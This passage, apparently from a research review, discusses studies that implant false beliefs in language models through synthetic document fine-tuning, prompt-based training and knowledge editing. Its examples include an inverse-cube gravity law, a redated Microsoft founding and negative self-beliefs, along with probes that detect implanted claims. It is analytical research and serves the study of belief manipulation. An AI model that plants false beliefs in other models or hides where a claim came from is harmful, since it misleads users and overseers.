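Prompting failed the robustness tests. When the researchers told a prompted model that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles, it often went back to the truth. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept the implanted claim, even through a four-turn debate with Claude, except when the claim was egregious. In the debate about Kansas, Claude asked how a 52 to 48 per cent vote could have brought in an abortion ban at once. The model replied that unexpectedly high rural turnout had decided the vote, and that the ban already existed but the courts had blocked it. Quine described this kind of defence, which keeps a claim by appealing to auxiliary assumptions. But the model didn't have to invent these assumptions, because the description used to generate its training documents included both.

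The third test used probes. A standard probe, trained on unrelated true and false statements, classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were again mainly egregious claims. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller Llama model and trained a probe to tell them apart. It detected most of the false ones, but missed all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events just before it.

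A probe that can pick out a claim may be detecting the style of the documents the model learned it from, rather than disbelief. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe relied partly on features that respond to how normal something is.

### Gravity with the wrong exponent

Many other facts depend on the law of gravity. To keep a planet in a circular orbit of radius r at speed v, gravity has to produce an acceleration of v²/r. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, which is false, then v²/r = k/r³ for some constant k, so v = √k/r, and the planet's year, 2πr/v, would be proportional to r². Under Newton's inverse-square law, it is proportional to r^1.5. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, so its year should last 30^1.5, or about 164, Earth years under Newton's law and 30², or 900, under the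 inverse-cube law. It completed a full orbit in 2011, 165 years after its discovery. Orbits would also be unstable under the inverse-cube law, and a small disturbance could send a planet spiralling into the Sun or out into space.

The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on this claim used the false law to solve physics problems. The claim also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false.

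The request may have prompted this answer, since a model told that a text contains an error can pick the most likely candidate without having doubted it before. That can't be the whole explanation, because models usually failed to find the error when the implanted claim was plausible. The gravity model's weights still contained something that conflicted with the false law. It may have been the many facts about orbits and tides that the documents never mentioned, which is how a web of beliefs would protect its core. Or the model may have kept the correct formula, which textbooks repeat constantly, alongside the new one.

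Other results show that belief in egregious claims depends more on having many different training documents and is more easily weakened by warnings that the claims are false. In one experiment, the researchers kept the amount of training constant but cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000. This hardly affected belief in the plausible claims, but belief in one egregious claim, about a made-up programming convention, fell from 80 to 50 per cent. In another, they opened every training document with a warning that it was synthetic and false. The model came to believe the plausible claims almost as firmly as it did without the warning, but its belief in the egregious ones was weaker.

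Abandoning a belief does not always mean it was shallow. Models often abandoned their implanted claims when a web search returned a detailed account of the real facts. But the original model was about as likely to abandon the truth when the search returned the false account.

### Believing whatever the prompt states

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand claims, with each document preceded by the claim it assumed, and tested the model on 25 new claims. They counted an answer as belief only if the model used the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did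 this 9 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, the figure rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000.

In one successful case, the prompt stated that Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in Seattle in 1978. The researchers then told a Llama model, trained in the same way, that records showed a Microsoft office in Albuquerque in 1975. The model answered that the company had operated in Albuquerque early on but was not founded there. It also gave 1978 as the year the founders wrote the program that made their names, though they wrote it in 1975. A single false sentence had led the model to reinterpret contrary evidence and revise a related belief.

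These beliefs were weaker under challenge than those from ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. The challenges included questions that assumed the real fact and conversations in which the user twice insisted that reliable sources said the opposite. Egregious claims and claims about events after the training cutoff both did badly.

The claims about later events were weak even though the model had no old beliefs about those events. This is surprising if a belief is hard to implant only because it has to displace an old one. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation for similar failures on questions that didn't challenge the claim is that the model had never heard of the events, so it treated the claim as something it had just read. A holist could add that the model had no related beliefs to support the claim. The claims held up well in Slocum and colleagues' models, which had read thousands of detailed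 documents about each such event. The holist's explanation would also fit Xu and colleagues' finding that facts are easier to dislodge when a model knows little about the subject, though neither team tested it.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of silent disbelief. They converted the model's activations into the words they pointed towards and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed a false claim. When the trained model processed one, they were about as rare as they were for true claims, so the trained model wasn't obviously pretending. In a further stage of training, however, the researchers rewarded models for not citing the prompt, which they acknowledge could have taught the models to avoid mentioning where a claim came from without making them believe it more firmly.

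### Why an implausible claim need not threaten the core

The classes in both studies reflect how strongly a claim conflicts with what the model already believes, so they track certainty more closely than centrality. A person could accept that honeybees fly at 80 miles an hour, that cakes need a very hot oven, or that New Zealand has a third main island, and have little to revise outside beekeeping, baking and the geography of one country. Slocum and colleagues put all three in the egregious class, along with the false law of gravity and the claim that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places, which would force the person to revise almost everything else they believe. A plausible claim can also have many consequences. If Syria's government had survived in December 2024, much of the region's later history would probably be different.

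Before any training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This was a good predictor of how well training would implant a claim, accounting for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less. A Bayesian would expect the probability to matter, whether or not anything else depended on the fact. Centrality might explain some of the remaining variation, but nobody has measured how much depends on each of the 24 facts, and with so few claims any pattern would be uncertain.

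Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason at increasing length about its implanted beliefs and consider whether they contradicted anything else it knew. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through in no more than about 10 per cent of cases. This striking result is less informative about centrality than it looks, because the only egregious claims in the experiment were those about cakes and the programming convention. Careful reasoning is most likely to expose a false claim that has many consequences, and the experiment didn't include any of the claims that conflict most widely with other knowledge.

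The method may also make central facts easier to replace. A false world comes with explanations of how the false claim fits with everything else, much as the forged adoption papers would make it easier for Emily to accept that her name is Ann. Slocum and colleagues wrote their worlds this way partly because the claim's consequences would otherwise be unclear. For instance, if gravity follows a cube law, either the year has a different length or something else keeps it the same.

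Researchers could use this to distinguish how much other beliefs depend on a claim from how certain the model is about it. They would choose two equally improbable claims, only one of which would require revising many other beliefs, and count how many documents it takes to implant each. They would then repeat the count with documents that never mention those revisions.

### An edited model compared with a Bayesian

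To test whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs that depend on it, researchers need to know which other beliefs ought to change. In 2024, Hase and colleagues created a small hypothetical world in which they could calculate this exactly. They generated sentences about it using names and properties from Wikidata, and made some properties depend on others. For example, a person's occupation depended on where they had studied, and their citizenship on where they were born. They then trained a model with 83 million parameters on this text alone, until it had memorised more than 90 per cent of 100,000 facts.

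For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. It estimated where each person had studied by counting the sentences about them, and how likely each occupation was by counting the occupations of everyone who had studied at the same place. In one test, they edited the language model so that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Bayesian model is then 95 per cent sure of this, that 60 per cent of people from that university are politicians, and that 10 per cent of people from her old school are. The probability that she is a politician is:

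0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575

In the actual test, Coates's most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned where she had studied but didn't draw this conclusion. Across all the edits that should have changed a second fact about the same person or thing, the model always gave the new answer to the edited question. Its agreement with the Bayesian model on the second fact fell from 97 per cent before the edit to 1 per cent afterwards. Its answers about other people hardly changed. The model also gave a high probability to the new sentence about Coates, but not to the statement that this sentence was true.

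The model clearly failed, but the 1 per cent figure is weaker evidence about revision in general than it appears. The model was tiny, and even before the edits it had never learned to handle "not", "and" or "or" consistently. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. The standard for a correct revision was also unusual. In this world, each sentence about someone's occupation was drawn afresh from the occupations typical of their place of study, so changing the place of study should override everything the model had read about the person's work. In ordinary life, someone who had often read that Coates produced films would still believe it after learning that she had studied elsewhere.

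Such a standard is much harder to set for core beliefs. Hase and colleagues, citing Quine and Ullian's web, point out that researchers would most like to test edits to these beliefs but are least able to score them. For example, nobody knows whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought cheese home and reported it as rock if the Moon were made of cheese, so nobody knows what a well-edited model should answer. Slocum and colleagues avoid this difficulty by deciding many of the answers when they write the false world, but the more they decide, the less the model has to infer.

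### Ripple effects

RippleEdits, a benchmark also published in 2024, tests how editing one fact affects related facts in ordinary pretrained models. If an athlete changes teams, their coach should change too, but their nationality should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, ran five editing methods on this benchmark with GPT-J. On average, the edited model gave the right new answer for 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed, but it lost 64.7 per cent of the facts it had known and should have kept.

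The second figure is easier to reach, because any wrong answer counts as a loss, while a fact that should change needs one particular new answer. Even so, the edits clearly spread to otherwise unrelated facts about the same subject. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) examined 11,427 facts from many fields and found that an edit can also disturb facts far from its own subject. The overlap between the model's internal representations of two facts helped predict whether editing one would disturb the other.

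Editing methods have improved since 2024. Some now use logical rules or databases of related facts to work out what should follow from an edit. Huang and colleagues' method lists the facts that should change and those that should stay before it changes the weights, and it improved both kinds of score by at least 7 per cent. Such gains don't show that a model's beliefs are better connected, because the editing method supplies the connections.

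Huang and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to draw the consequences of an edited fact when that fact and related ones were already entangled in the original weights, so that changing one tended to change the others. This is relevant to holism because it suggests that a model learns some of the right connections in its original training, though the finding is only a correlation.

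Training on synthetic documents spreads a change further than the early editing methods did, largely because the documents are varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of kinds. Simple paraphrases of the false world worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on tests of indirect consequences. A model seems to connect a new belief with its other beliefs mainly when it is trained on many texts that use the belief in different ways. People make some of these connections on their own, since someone who learns that a bridge has closed doesn't need to read about every journey it affects.

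Synthetic document fine-tuning has unwanted effects too. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the Ondari River. Models fine-tuned this way on one false claim each had become worse at telling the difference. Perhaps they had learned that unfamiliar things tend to be real, which doesn't follow from any of the claims.

### Core beliefs in the psychotherapist's sense

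Therapists use "core belief" to mean something different from Quine's core. In Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy, a core belief is a basic belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable". It is central in that it shapes the rules a person lives by, what they notice and remember, how they explain events, and the thoughts that come to mind when something goes wrong.

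In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on the reactions of someone who holds a belief would produce that belief in the model. They used six beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, they fine-tuned ten openly available models on 343 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as someone with that belief might react. The reactions almost never named the belief. They then gave the models a questionnaire with six answers to each question, one for each belief.

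On the five kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, such as how the model would cope with a problem or explain an event, the models chose the belief they had learned 31 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Before training, they had chosen each belief a sixth of the time on average. The learned belief accounted for about half of the choices with the same tone, compared with the third expected if training had only made the models gloomier and raised choices of all three negative beliefs equally. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable".

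The training also changed behaviour in tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. When "I don't know" was an option, models trained as incapable chose it 7 to 16 percentage points more often than models trained as capable. The two versions did about equally well when they had to answer, so the gap didn't come from a difference in knowledge. Even on questions that both could answer correctly, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often. A one-line belief about ability would presumably affect a person similarly.

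It is less certain that the models acquired a belief. Some replies are more likely than others whatever the situation. When Wu and colleagues allowed for this in one Llama model, the shift fell to 6 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over the others. The training may therefore have made certain kinds of sentence more likely in every situation, without giving the model a belief to apply. That would explain the questionnaire answers better than the refusals to answer factual questions, which hardly resemble remarks about a late bus. Alternatively, the model may have adopted a character and relied on what it had read about how such people think and behave. The connections would then be real, but they would come from human psychology rather than from one claim being evidence for another.

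Wu and colleagues found no sign of the hierarchy in Beck's theory. If a core belief is the source of the rest, training on it should affect reactions more than training on reactions affects it. But the shifts were similar in size at every level, and varying which level was trained revealed no preferred direction of spread. The study examined how beliefs are connected but didn't test whether the new ones survived contrary evidence, so it leaves open how well they are protected.

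### Whether this amounts to a web with a core

In Quine's web, a change to one belief should spread to others connected to it by evidence. Some changes in these experiments spread this way, such as the redated Microsoft program and the estimates about distant planets, but editing one fact about a subject often damaged unrelated facts about it. Language models seem to have a web in which some beliefs are linked by evidence and others by shared subjects, similar wording or the habits of human characters.

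The resistance of egregious claims also has two possible explanations. A false law of gravity conflicts with thousands of other things a model has learned, and these could still indicate that the law is false after training. But the original fact may have survived merely because the model's confidence in it was so high. The second explanation also covers the cake temperature and the speed of bees, on which hardly anything depends, so it is the simpler explanation for the class as a whole. The first could still contribute in the cases of gravity and arithmetic.

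A believer could produce all of these results if it gave up its least certain beliefs first and its beliefs were linked partly by evidence and partly by association. None of these experiments compared facts that are equally certain but differ in how much depends on them.
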